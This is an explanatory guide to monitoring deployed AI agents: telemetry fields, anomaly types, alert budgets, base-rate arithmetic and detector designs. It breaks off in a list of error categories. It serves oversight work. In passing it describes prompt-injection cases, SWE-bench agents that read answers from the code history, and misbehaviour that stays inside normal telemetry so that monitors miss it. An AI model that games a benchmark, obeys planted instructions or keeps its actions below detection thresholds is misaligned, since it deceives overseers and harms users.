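# Monitoring AI agents in deployment: detecting abnormal behaviour and avoiding false alarms caused by context

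## What agent monitoring records and what counts as an anomaly

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. Agent monitoring means recording what agents do while they work for real users and searching the records for behaviour that needs a person's attention. The system that does this, the monitor, collects measurements and logs from running agents (telemetry). Its detector scores the telemetry, and the monitor raises an alert when a score is high enough.

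Monitoring has become more necessary as agents have moved from looking things up to changing things. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, report that between November 2024 and February 2026, "action" tools, which edit files, run code or carry out financial transactions, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use. They also cite an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. To catch such a session early, a monitor has to pick it out from many harmless ones, which often look odd too.

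### One session, step by step

Suppose a wholesaler runs an agent that answers questions about its stock. A buyer asks which items will run out before Friday's delivery. A session is one run of the agent, from that request to the end of the work.

The model can query the stock database only by writing a request for a tool call, which gives the tool's name and arguments. The program around the model runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The figures below are invented but typical in size. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write.

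| Step | What happens | Telemetry by default | Only if the operator opts in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The buyer's question reaches the agent | Start time, agent name and version, conversation identifier | Text of the question |
| First model call | The model reads the instructions, the question and the list of tools, and asks for a stock lookup | Model name, 1,900 tokens in, 45 out, 1.8 seconds, reason the model stopped | Instructions, messages, tool definitions |
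| Tool call | The program runs the lookup | Tool name, call identifier, 0.4 seconds | Arguments (warehouse, date) |
| Result | The database returns its rows | An error type, such as a timeout, if the call failed | The rows |
| Second model call | The model reads the rows and writes a reply | 2,600 tokens in, 210 out, 3.1 seconds | Messages |
| Answer | The buyer receives the reply | End time; 5.3 seconds in all | Text of the answer |

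The fields follow the formats of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common standards for telemetry. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* cover the agent's whole run, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* cover the tool call.

The second model call takes in more tokens than the first because the program resends the whole history with the rows added. Token counts therefore rise with every step of a long session, even when the agent does nothing wrong. Cost can't be read directly from the input total either, because OpenTelemetry includes cached tokens in it, and providers usually bill those at a lower price. OpenTelemetry also records cached tokens in a separate field.

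The right-hand column contains most of what a reviewer would need to judge an agent's conduct, but it is empty by default. The default fields can show that an agent called the e-mail tool at 14:02 and that the call took 0.3 seconds, but not who received the message or what was in it. OpenTelemetry leaves the text out because prompts and outputs are often large and sensitive, and privacy rules may restrict where an operator can keep them. An operator who wants the text can add it to the telemetry records, which suits testing before release, or keep it in a separate store with its own access controls and record only a reference. OpenTelemetry recommends the separate store for production systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern.

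Some organisations run an agent whose prompts and reasoning the supplier keeps confidential, so they cannot record them. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes a detector for this situation that uses the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls. An operator can collect these at a gateway, a server through which the calls pass, without access to the agent's internal state.

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that cost would make it impractical for a bank whose agents check new clients to keep every model call, reasoning step and tool call. Separately, several companies hold the data and do not share it. The common format for these records is also unfinished. According to a vendor's page, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved its generative AI conventions into a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. A renamed field can look like a missing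 reading, so anyone building a monitor on these fields should note which version the agents emit.

### Metrics, logs and traces

Telemetry comes in three main forms, which OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* defines as follows.

- A **metric** is a number aggregated over a period, such as the error rate in the last five minutes. For model calls the standard metrics include duration, token usage and the time to the first token of the reply.
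- A **log** is a message with a timestamp, for example "stock lookup failed: timeout". It need not belong to any particular request.
- A **trace** links, under one identifier, all operations that belong to one request. Its units are spans. Each span covers one operation and carries a name, times and further details. The buyer's question produces a root span of 5.3 seconds, with three spans beneath it for the two model calls and the lookup.

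Metrics cost little to store and show changes across many sessions, but they are poor at revealing a single bad session. If one session in two thousand reads the entire customer file, the hourly average hardly moves. A trace keeps the steps of a session together, so an engineer can see which one was slow. To see what the agent was doing, a reviewer needs the trajectory, the ordered record of what the agent wrote, did and received. The operator must have captured the text for this record to exist.

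### Point, contextual and collective anomalies

A detector compares each new reading with a baseline, which is a description of normal behaviour. An anomaly is a reading that departs from the baseline, whatever the cause. *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009), a survey covering card fraud, medicine and computer intrusion, sorts anomalies into three kinds.

A point anomaly is a single reading that is extreme compared with all the others. The survey's example is a card payment far above the holder's usual range. If the stock agent's sessions normally use about 5,000 tokens, a session that uses 900,000 is a point anomaly, and a fixed limit will catch it.

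A contextual anomaly is abnormal only in particular circumstances. Chandola and colleagues describe a shopper who usually spends $100 a week but spends $1,000 in Christmas week. Spending $1,000 in a week in July would be an anomaly, although the same amount in Christmas week is not. The date is a contextual attribute, which defines the circumstances, and the amount is a behavioural attribute, which is judged in those circumstances. Similarly, the stock agent may read the whole stock table on the night of the quarterly count, but the same read on a Sunday in mid-quarter is worth investigating. Whoever sets up the problem has to specify the relevant context, such as the date of the count, because the detector does not identify it automatically.

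Conversely, a reading can be extreme compared with the whole record but ordinary for the moment when it occurred. A detector that ignores context will flag it anyway, and many false alarms start this way.

A collective anomaly is a group of related readings that is odd as a whole, although each reading may be unremarkable alone. The survey's example is a buffer overflow (a common way of breaking into a program), followed by a remote login and then a file transfer on a computer. This sequence is typical of an attack over the web followed by the copying of data. Similarly, the stock agent might look up a supplier, change that supplier's bank details and approve an order from the same firm. It does each of these things on most days, but doing them in that order within one session looks like payment fraud. Repetition can also be a collective anomaly, as when an agent runs the same lookup forty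 times in a row.

In 2009 Chandola and colleagues observed that most research on anomaly detection algorithms dealt with simple anomalies, while the interesting anomalies in most applications were complex, meaning contextual or collective. Agent records are likely to contain both complex kinds because the records are ordered sequences and agents work in changing conditions.

### Faults, harmless changes and misbehaviour

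Many people who run agents use "anomaly" for anything that goes wrong. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent System Operations*, a survey of how to keep agent systems running, define it as any event that disrupts a task or prevents its completion, whether before, during or after execution. Their categories take in invented facts, misconfigured tool servers, floods of messages between agents and unauthorised tool calls. That is workable for someone whose job is to keep a service up. For someone who watches conduct it puts a broken server and a data theft under one word, and the two call for different responses. It is better to keep four terms apart:

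- An **anomaly** is a reading that departs from the baseline. The word leaves the cause open.
- A **technical fault** is a breakdown in the machinery, such as a database that times out. Engineers repair it.
- A **harmless change** is a new kind of normal. Users start asking for monthly forecasts, or the operator installs a model version that writes longer answers. The remedy is to update the baseline.
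- **Misbehaviour** is an agent acting outside its task or permissions, through error, manipulation or its own choice. Someone has to stop the agent and find out what it did.

A technical fault can lead to misbehaviour. For example, an agent whose lookup fails may try a different set of credentials. Misbehaviour can also occur without a fault in the agent itself. Wang and colleagues point out that outsiders can induce it through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent reads. Srikumar and Nguyen recount a case in which instructions hidden in a web page directed Perplexity's Comet agent to a user's banking site to extract the user's credentials.

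Misbehaviour can also occur without any anomaly in the telemetry. Suppose a supplier hides a sentence in a product description telling any AI reader to recommend double the usual order. The stock agent reads it and complies. The session has two model calls and one lookup, lasts 5.3 seconds and uses about 4,800 tokens, like hundreds of others that week. The manipulation is visible only in the text of the product description and in one number in the answer. Wang and colleagues describe a similar gap without an attacker. An agent looking for the root cause of a failure can finish without any visible abnormality and still fail at its task because it stopped too early or did not look closely enough.

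Deliberate concealment makes misbehaviour harder to detect, since malicious actors, as Chandola and colleagues note, often adapt until their actions appear normal. Misbehaviour can also be missed because it is common. If many agents take the same illicit shortcut, the shortcut becomes part of the baseline. On SWE-bench, a test of programming skill, some agents found the answers in the history of the code they were supposed to repair. Programmers ordinarily read that history. *Hodoscope* (2026) presents a tool that addresses this problem by comparing groups, such as different models on the same tasks. It summarises every tool call, places similar summaries close together on a map and highlights the regions where one group is denser than the others. The tool found the SWE-bench exploit without being given a description of it. This is encouraging, but people had already found the exploit, and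 groups are easier to match on a benchmark than in live use.

### Rules for known bad actions

A rule-based detector, the older alternative, compares each step with a list of forbidden actions, such as reading a password file, sending mail outside the company or calling a payment tool without approval. It needs no baseline, so it works on an agent's first day, and a slow network does not affect it. The reviewer also knows at once why an alert fired. However, some rules need the arguments of the tool call, which default telemetry omits.

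Rules miss whatever their writers did not foresee. A rule that flags one command for copying the password file will miss an agent that opens the file with a different command. Anomaly detection can catch behaviour that nobody thought to prohibit, but it misses misbehaviour within the normal range and flags much that is merely new. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that confining agents with sandboxes and capability limits is no substitute for monitoring them, because confinement alone assumes that one can predict the failures. Relying only on a list of rules assumes the same, which is the best reason to accept an anomaly detector's extra alarms. A sensible monitor uses rules for actions that can be specified in advance and anomaly detection for the rest.

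### Contextual confounds and the two kinds of error

A contextual confound is a circumstance outside the agent's conduct that changes a monitored metric, making normal behaviour look like misbehaviour or hiding real misbehaviour. One afternoon the stock agent takes 15.9 seconds over a session that normally takes 5.3, because the finance department is running its month-end report on the same database and the lookup takes 11 seconds instead of 0.4. The agent has sent its usual query and given a correct answer, but a monitor with a fixed limit on response time may flag this session and every other one that uses the database until the report is done. The slowdown can also hide misbehaviour, since a session that is slow because the agent is copying out the whole table no longer stands out.

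An alert on a harmless session is a false positive. A misbehaving session that passes without an alert is a false negative. Three measures follow:

- The **false positive rate** is the share of harmless sessions that the monitor flags.
- **Recall** is the share of misbehaving sessions that the monitor flags.
- **Precision** is the share of alerts that mark real misbehaviour. It depends heavily on how rare misbehaviour is.

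High recall is easy to achieve on its own, since a monitor that flags every session misses nothing. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites two detectors that read OpenTelemetry traces. It gives "up to 98% detection" for one, but that figure doesn't measure how many harmless sessions the detector also flags. The other, trained on 35,000 synthetic traces, had a false positive rate of 66.7% on harmless data.

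Whether an alert is a false positive also depends on its purpose. The alert on the slow afternoon was correct for the engineers who maintain the wholesaler's database, because the database was slow, but it was a false positive for a reviewer looking for misbehaviour. A team that combines both verdicts in one total will not know the precision of its alerts for either purpose.

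## Setting the number of alerts reviewers can handle

The alert budget is the number of alerts that a team's reviewers can examine properly in a day. A team should set it before building a detector, because it limits how many false alarms the detector can raise. If a reviewer needs ten minutes to read a session's trajectory and decide whether the agent did anything wrong, one person can examine about 50 alerts in a working day. If the monitor raises 1,000 that day, about 950 go unread, and the team can't tell which of them mattered.

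The operator controls the number of alerts by setting a threshold, the score above which the monitor raises an alert. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more misbehaviour. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) treats the choice as a matter of catching as many harmful sessions as possible within a fixed limit on false alarms.

### From base rate to precision

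Precision depends on the recall r, the false positive rate f and the base rate b, which is the share of all sessions that contain misbehaviour. Real alerts make up a share b × r of all sessions, and false alarms a share (1 − b) × f. Bayes' rule divides the real alerts by all alerts:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

An operator might have 100,000 sessions a day, 10 of which contain misbehaviour, and a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The monitor would catch 9 of the 10, but it would also flag about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless sessions. Precision would be 9 in 1,009, or 0.9%. A reviewer who checked 50 of these alerts at random each day would find a real case about once every two days.

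Better recall would hardly help, because a monitor that caught all 10 cases would still raise the 1,000 false alarms, and its precision would be 1%. The false positive rate has to fall. For half of all alerts to be real, the monitor can raise only 9 false alarms alongside its 9 correct alerts, which requires a rate of about 0.009%. A budget of 50 alerts allows 41 false alarms, or a rate of about 0.04%. Both figures assume that recall stays at 90% when the operator raises the threshold, which is optimistic.

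The alert budget is also the safer target because operators rarely know the base rate of misbehaviour. If only one session a day contained misbehaviour, the false-positive rate needed for half the alerts to be real would drop tenfold, to 0.0009%. The false-positive rate that fits a budget of 50 alerts would barely change, because nearly all the alerts are false in either case.

For the same reason, precision measured on a benchmark is a poor guide to precision in live use. Harmful sessions are rare in live use but common in test sets built to study them. In one part of Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, about half the sessions are harmful. A monitor with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate would have a precision of 90% there, but only 0.09% in the worked example. Pramod and colleagues therefore report recall at a fixed limit on false positives.

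### Axelsson's argument and the replies to it

Axelsson applied this reasoning to computer security in a 1999 paper and a longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base-rate fallacy is the common habit of judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is.

Axelsson imagined a small installation that writes a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusive. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, there would be 100 false alarms a day and a precision of about 2%, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care about the alarms at that point. When he compared this requirement with published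 tests, the anomaly detectors had false positive rates at least ten times too high. Some detectors that matched known attack patterns came close to meeting it.

Axelsson acknowledged that his base rate was a guess, that he treated all intrusions as equally hard to detect, and that he chose the ten-record event for convenience. He took 50% as the largest share of false alarms an operator would tolerate, relying on studies of power stations and other industrial plants because nobody had run such experiments in computer security.

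Later replies accept the arithmetic and look for ways to manage its consequences. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies to govern the response to signals, because acting on every signal is costly but ignoring them makes the system useless. Erbacher and colleagues (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argue that researchers should analyse false positives as closely as true positives.

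Evidence from security operations centres, the teams that handle an organisation's security alerts, suggests that such analysis would be useful. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners in these centres and interviewed 21. The practitioners attributed most of their supposed false positives to "benign triggers", which are correct alarms set off by activity with a legitimate explanation. If agent alerts are similar, a monitor with access to the explanation could remove many of them without raising the threshold.

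### Alert volumes from agent monitors

Published tests of agent monitors allow far more false alarms than reviewers in the worked case could handle. Pramod and colleagues allow a false-positive rate of 10%, which would produce 10,000 false alarms a day in that case. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) use the same rate to test a detector that compares each run with successful runs. They calculate a precision of 25% when 5% of runs fail and 6% when 1% do. Those figures imply a recall of roughly 63%, which would give a precision of about 0.06% if 1 in 10,000 runs failed. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that such a monitor should rank runs for people to review.

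False alarm rates also vary widely between models given the same task. *AgentForesight* (2026) compares language models that watch runs of several cooperating agents and try to flag the step where a run goes wrong. On safe runs, the false alarm rate was 2.37% for a model trained for the task, 43% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 98% for the small open model Gemma3-4B. Even the lowest rate would produce about 2,400 false alarms a day in the worked case.

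Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms can stop a monitor from raising any alerts. When *PrefixGuard* (2026) set its monitor a false alarm budget of 10%, 25 of 48 runs of the monitor raised no alert on any test session. The monitor sorts sessions into a limited number of risk states, and successful sessions reached the highest state so often that alerting on it would have exceeded the budget. To tune a monitor to a budget, a team therefore needs scores with many distinct values, at least among the most suspicious sessions.

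Vendors sometimes publish only the number of alerts their monitors raise. Codenotary, which sells an agent monitor called AgentMon, announced in June 2026 that it was monitoring more than 3 million agent interactions a day and that about 7% of them, roughly 210,000, triggered a detection. The company does not say what share of these were confirmed, so the figure could reflect widespread misbehaviour or many false alarms. The detections also include exposed passwords, excessive token use and repeated retries, and many of the last two may be technical faults. Reviewing every detection for one minute would take 3,500 hours a day across the company's customers.

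### How repeated checks add up

A low error rate per check still produces many false alarms if the monitor checks often. Suppose it checks 20 metrics for each agent every five minutes, or 288 times a day. That makes 5,760 checks per agent per day. The monitor raises an alarm when a reading is more than three standard deviations above the metric's mean, a one-sided "three-sigma" limit. If harmless readings follow a normal distribution, 0.135% of them exceed this limit. Even if no agent does anything wrong, the monitor raises about 7.8 false alarms per agent per day, or about 1,555 for 200 agents.

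Metrics usually move together, because a long session uses more tokens, costs more and takes more time. This correlation makes the alarms cluster but doesn't change their expected number. In the extreme case where all 20 metrics rise and fall together, an agent has false alarms in only one window every two or three days, but all 20 metrics fire at once, so the average is still 7.8 alarms a day. A team can save work by grouping simultaneous alarms into one item for review.

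Heavy-tailed readings, in which extreme values are more common than a normal distribution predicts, cause more false alarms. Durations and costs are often heavy-tailed. For example, if readings follow a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation, 0.69% of them exceed the three-sigma limit, and each agent has about 40 false alarms a day. A limit of about 3.9 standard deviations would produce 50 alarms a day across the 200 agents if readings were normal, but about 3,800 with this heavier tail. It is better to set the limit from the measured distribution of harmless readings than from a formula.

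False alarms also accumulate within a session when a detector scores every step. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) calculates that a 5% false positive rate per check gives a harmless session a 40% chance of at least one alarm after 10 independent checks, and 64% after 20. Real checks are not independent. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) tested a detector on agents that another agent was pressing to reveal a secret, using a threshold that flagged 5% of model calls in harmless control sessions. Sessions in which the agent kept refusing had a median of 23 scored calls. If errors had been independent, the detector would have flagged about 69% of those sessions, but it flagged 59% because the flags clustered.

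At that threshold the detector caught 82% of the calls that leaked the secret. Raghav then chose a stricter threshold that flagged only about one in twenty refusing sessions, and the detector caught 26% of the leaking sessions by their first leak. A team should therefore state its alert limit in the unit that reviewers open, normally the session, and compare detectors using the same unit.

### What false alarms do to reviewers

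Evidence on alert fatigue comes mostly from computer security. Srikumar and Nguyen repeat a 71% burnout rate among security operations centre staff, but a burnout rate doesn't measure how many false alarms a person can handle. An experiment can measure this more directly.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) split volunteers into two groups and had them judge simulated alarms about users who had logged in from two distant cities within an impossibly short time. The volunteers came from a university's security courses, security office and computing mailing lists. In one group, 50% of the alarms were false (a precision of 50%), matching Axelsson's assumption. In the other, 86% were false (a precision of 14%). The analysis covered 51 people.

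The group with more false alarms took about 40% longer. A median of 33% of the alarms its members escalated were real, compared with 80% in the other group. The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of real alarms they recognised, with medians of 86% and 83%. The mean share was lower in the group with more false alarms, at 69% compared with 78%, so a study of this size could have missed a moderate effect.

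In the worked case, 41 of the 50 budgeted alerts are false, or 82%, which is close to the harder condition in the 2023 experiment. At that level, reviewers might still find most of the real cases, but work more slowly and escalate more cases unnecessarily. With the original false positive rate of 1%, more than 99% of alerts are false. The same report describes a 2018 experiment by Sawyer and Hancock on phishing e-mails, in which people did become worse at detecting the malicious ones, but only when 99% of the e-mails were harmless. Neither experiment shows how someone performs after months of such work, since the sessions in the 2023 experiment lasted about an hour.

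Real alert volumes can far exceed these conditions. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the security centre of a US supercomputing facility. The centre had nine staff and received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. From 2020, an automatic system handled some of them. Only 0.01% of alerts related to successful attacks, while 49% were benign triggers and at least 27% were failed attempts. The network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period. Yang and colleagues warn that one research site with an unusually open network may not represent others.

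Reviewers also make mistakes on the alerts they examine. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security centre real alarms from their own workplace, and 83% of their decisions were correct. The figure is rough because the group was so small, but a team that assumes perfect review will overestimate what its monitor catches.

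### Choosing a threshold by cost

A team's budget limits how many alerts it can review, but whether a review is worthwhile depends on the costs of reviewing and of missing misbehaviour. Let R be the cost of one review and M the cost of a missed case that a review would have prevented. If a session has probability p of containing misbehaviour, not reviewing it costs p × M on average, so a review is worthwhile when p is greater than R / M. If a review costs $20 and a missed case costs $50,000, the team should review any session with more than a 0.04% chance of misbehaviour. If a missed case costs $1,000, the cut-off rises to 2%. The cut-off applies to the least suspicious session that triggers an alert, so precision across all alerts will be higher.

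The table applies both costs to the worked case at four thresholds, using invented but plausible recall figures. Total cost is the cost of all reviews plus the cost of missed cases.

| False positive rate | Recall | Alerts a day | Cost of reviews | Total cost, $1,000 per miss | Total cost, $50,000 per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 40% | 14 | $280 | $6,280 | $300,280 |
| 0.04% | 60% | 46 | $920 | **$4,920** | $200,920 |
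| 0.2% | 80% | 208 | $4,160 | $6,160 | $104,160 |
| 1% | 90% | 1,009 | $20,180 | $21,180 | **$70,180** |

When a missed case costs $1,000, the cheapest threshold happens to produce few enough alerts for one reviewer. When a missed case costs $50,000, the cheapest threshold produces 1,009 alerts with a precision of 0.9%, and would need about 20 reviewers. Low precision therefore doesn't prove that a threshold is bad. A team with one reviewer would still have to use the second row, but the extra cost of about $130,000 a day would be an argument for hiring more reviewers. A language model that examines alerts first could also let the same reviewers cover more alerts, provided it dismisses few real cases. The last row probably understates the cost, though, because it assumes that reviewers recognise every real case among a thousand false alarms.

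Few operators can put a reliable figure on M. Gao describes two approaches, weighing benefits against costs or maximising detection under a limit on false alarms, and uses the second because the experiments did not measure costs. Rough cost estimates are still useful for dividing a budget between agents. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend heavier monitoring where the stakes are higher, and contrast an agent that summarises meeting notes with one that runs compliance checks on loan applications. The loan agent should have a lower threshold and a larger share of the reviewers' time.

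Setting a strict limit also requires a lot of harmless data. An operator who wants 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 5% needs at least 59 independent harmless sessions to set any threshold, according to Gao's formula. A budget of 50 alerts allows a rate of only 0.04%, which requires about 7,500 sessions by the same formula. The limit is reliable only if live sessions resemble the ones used to set the threshold. In one of Gao's tests, thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced between 18.7% and 20%, which would roughly double the number of false alarms reviewers handle.

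## Building a first detector from agent records

A detector turns the records of an agent's work into a score. The simplest detectors compare one number with a limit, while the most complex read the internal activations of the agent's model. Most teams should begin with simple detectors, because they need little data and a reviewer can see at once why they raised an alert. They also provide a baseline for judging more complex detectors.

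The behaviour worth measuring depends on the agent. The AWS guidance page *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* suggests tracking outgoing e-mails and retrievals across customers' data for a customer-support agent, and commits and commands for a coding agent. Each kind of agent needs its own baseline, because a threshold that suits one will cause false alarms or missed detections on the other.

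### Fixed limits

A fixed limit triggers an alert when a single reading, such as the tokens a session has used, passes a constant. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* suggests initial limits of five times the average tokens per session, three times the usual rate of tool calls and twice the average cost of a multi-agent workflow. It also suggests an alert when an agent's stored memory doubles within an hour.

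The stock agent averages about 5,000 tokens a session, so its limit would be 25,000. If a fault makes it repeat the same lookup, the program resends the growing history with each model call, and the seventh call takes the session past the limit.

Fixed limits catch runaway loops and floods of calls well, but they miss anything that stays under the limit, such as the supplier's hidden instruction to double an order, which leaves the session at about 4,800 tokens. They also work poorly for agents whose tasks vary. A coding agent might use a hundred times as many tokens to restructure a program as to fix a typo, so a session at five times the average may be ordinary work.

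### Z-scores and their robust form

A z-score compares a reading with the normal spread of that metric:

z = (reading − mean) / standard deviation

The limit is therefore tighter for metrics that vary less. The score catches single readings that are extreme for their metric, but extreme readings in the baseline can hide later ones by inflating the mean and standard deviation. Suppose nine baseline sessions of the stock agent used 4,600, 4,700, 4,800, 4,800, 4,900, 5,000, 5,000, 5,100 and 5,300 tokens, and a tenth got stuck in a loop and used 60,000. The mean is then 10,420 and the standard deviation about 17,400. A later session that uses 30,000 tokens has a z-score of 1.1 and passes unnoticed. Even the 60,000-token session scores only 2.85, the highest score possible for a reading in a baseline of ten.

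The robust form replaces the mean with the median. It replaces the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the readings from their own median:

robust z = (reading − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when readings follow a normal distribution. In the example the median is 4,950 and the MAD is 150, so the 30,000-token session scores about 113.

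The robust score can also be too strict. A harmless session in which the buyer asks about more items than usual uses 5,700 tokens and scores 3.4 against the same baseline. If more than half the readings are identical, as with an agent that nearly always makes one tool call, the MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero. A fixed limit works better for such counts. For durations and costs, taking logarithms first reduces the effect of the long upper tail.

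AWS advises teams to collect two to four weeks of baseline data before setting thresholds, then to issue a warning at two standard deviations and a critical alert at three. It argues that detectors with too little history produce false positives, which make people lose confidence in them. That is plausible, but AWS offers no evidence for the baseline period, the two thresholds or its fixed multiples. In the earlier example of 200 agents with 20 metrics each, a threshold of three standard deviations produced about 1,555 false alarms a day. A threshold of two would produce about 26,000, even if harmless readings followed a normal distribution.

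The figures can serve as a starting point if nobody has to answer the alerts yet. A team can run the detector silently during the baseline period, sort the scores and choose the threshold that would have produced as many alerts as its budget allows. If an agent runs 2,000 sessions a day and is allotted two of the daily alerts, the threshold is the score that one session in a thousand exceeds.

### Control charts and seasonal bands

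A control chart follows a metric over time and looks for small changes that persist. One common form, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart, keeps a running total S of how far recent z-scores exceed a small allowance:

new S = the larger of 0 and (old S + z − 0.5)

The chart signals when S passes 5. A run of slightly high readings raises S, while readings near the mean bring it back towards zero. If the mean rises by one standard deviation, the chart signals after about 10 readings on average, whereas a three-sigma limit takes about 44. The chart also gives fewer false alarms, about one per 930 harmless readings compared with one per 740 for the limit. These figures assume that the readings are independent and normally distributed.

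The chart therefore suits gradual changes, such as an agent starting to copy a few extra records in every session. It flags a period rather than a specific session, so a reviewer still has to find the sessions responsible. It also reacts to harmless changes, such as a new model version. Agent metrics often stay high for hours when demand is high, which violates the chart's assumption that measurements are independent and causes extra false alarms.

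Seasonal bands account for normal variation that follows the clock. The detector keeps a separate centre and spread for each part of a cycle, such as each hour of the week, and flags readings outside the band for that hour. It can catch the stock agent reading the whole table on a Sunday night even if the same volume would be normal on a Monday morning. AWS recommends its own product for this, CloudWatch anomaly detection, which learns bands that adapt to seasons and trends.

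Bands need more history than AWS's advice implies. Two to four weeks of data give only two to four hourly totals for each hour of the week. With four totals from a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate. A team with little history would do better with a few broad periods, such as working hours, nights and weekends. Even a well-measured band will flag a quarterly stock count that the baseline did not include, and it will flag a rush of requests at an unusual hour unless the detector models load directly.

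### Isolation forests

An isolation forest uses several metrics together to find unusual sessions. Its input is a row of numbers for each session, such as tokens, duration, tool calls and distinct tools. The algorithm picks one of these metrics at random, picks a random threshold between its lowest and highest values, and splits the sessions there. It repeats this within each group until every session is in a group of its own. An unusual session has few others close to it, so it takes fewer splits to isolate.

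The algorithm builds many such trees from random samples and averages the number of divisions, h, for each session:

score = 2^(−h / c)

Here c is the average number of divisions expected for a sample of that size, about 10.2 for 256 sessions. A session isolated after four divisions scores 0.76, and one isolated after twelve scores 0.44. Scores near 1 suggest an anomaly, while scores below 0.5 are ordinary.

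The method needs no labelled examples of misbehaviour, and it can flag a session that is moderately unusual in several ways without crossing any single limit. Irrelevant features weaken it, because many of the random divisions are made on them. Similar anomalies can also be harder to detect, because each takes more divisions to isolate when it has close neighbours. The score does not show which feature was unusual, and session totals do not record the order of events.

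### Models of action sequences

The simplest sequence detector counts how often one tool follows another in harmless sessions. Suppose the stock agent changes a supplier's bank details after 1% of supplier lookups, and approves an order after 0.5% of such changes. The fraud described earlier consists of these three actions in order, so its probability after a lookup is 1 in 20,000. The detector can use the negative logarithm of this probability as its score.

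This catches ordinary actions in an unusual order. However, long sessions accumulate high scores just because they contain more steps. Dividing by the number of steps corrects for that, but then one rare action barely raises the score of a long, otherwise harmless session. Scoring each session by its rarest step avoids this problem but flags many sessions that contain a single unfamiliar step. A detector that reads only tool names also misses misuse that is visible only in the arguments.

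*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) reports the same dilution in detectors that read the text of each step. These detectors use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text so that similar texts have similar lists. Advani first averaged the embeddings of all the steps in a trajectory and looked for outliers among the averages. An isolation forest reached an F1 of 0.53. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal examples, reached 0.55. A variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild normal examples, reached 0.69.

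F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is low if either precision or recall is low. It also depends on the share of anomalies in the test, which was about 46% here. A detector that flagged every trajectory would have scored about 0.63, higher than both the isolation forest and the support vector machine. Advani attributes their low scores to averaging, since one bad step among ten hardly changes the mean.

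Advani then trained an embedding model to place each task close to its own trajectory, so that a large distance would indicate a plan that did not fit the task. F1 rose to about 0.82. The method still ignored the order of steps, and training on one trajectory format could worsen results on another.

The final model also accounts for the order of the steps. A recurrent network reads them one at a time and compresses them into 128 numbers, from which a second network rebuilds the sequence. The reconstruction error is the difference between the original and rebuilt sequences, usually measured as the average squared difference. A network trained only on valid trajectories rebuilds familiar patterns more accurately than unfamiliar ones, so a large error suggests an anomaly. Training combines this error with a measure of how well the trajectory matches the task. On a validation set, matching alone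 scored 0.82, reconstruction alone 0.75 and the combination 0.92.

Advani trained the model on 5,752 valid trajectories from two public collections, Galileo and AgentAlign. The main test used 1,000 other valid trajectories and 836 corrupted ones. The model's F1 was 0.88 for Galileo, 0.94 for AgentAlign and 0.92 overall. Gemini Flash 1.5, a general language model used as a judge, scored slightly higher at 0.95 but took about 600 milliseconds per trajectory, compared with 32 for Advani's model. The precision and recall of Advani's model imply a false positive rate of about 5%, or about 5,000 false alarms a day in the worked example of 100,000 sessions a day.

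The corrupted trajectories also limit what the test can show. GPT-5 made them by inserting one to three steps that did not belong, such as closing the music application during a search for new music. Both published examples are two steps longer than the originals, so a detector might have caught some of the corrupted trajectories by length alone. A hijacked agent may instead carry out a coherent plan for the attacker.

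Advani also tested the model on 3,802 trajectories from a security benchmark, RAS-Eval, where recall was 0.86, and on 184 failures from multi-agent systems, where it was 0.92. Neither set contained harmless trajectories, so these tests could not measure false alarms. The model also performed worse on longer trajectories, with F1 falling from 0.96 for those of two to five steps to 0.87 for those of eleven or more.

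### Training on labelled errors

A detector that learns only normal behaviour can't say what went wrong. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, instead trained a language model on labelled errors and required it to name the first faulty step. They used three categories of error:

- **Task failure:** the agent reasons wrongly or takes a wrong action, and does not complete the task.
- **Process inefficiency:** the agent completes the task but takes loops or detours.
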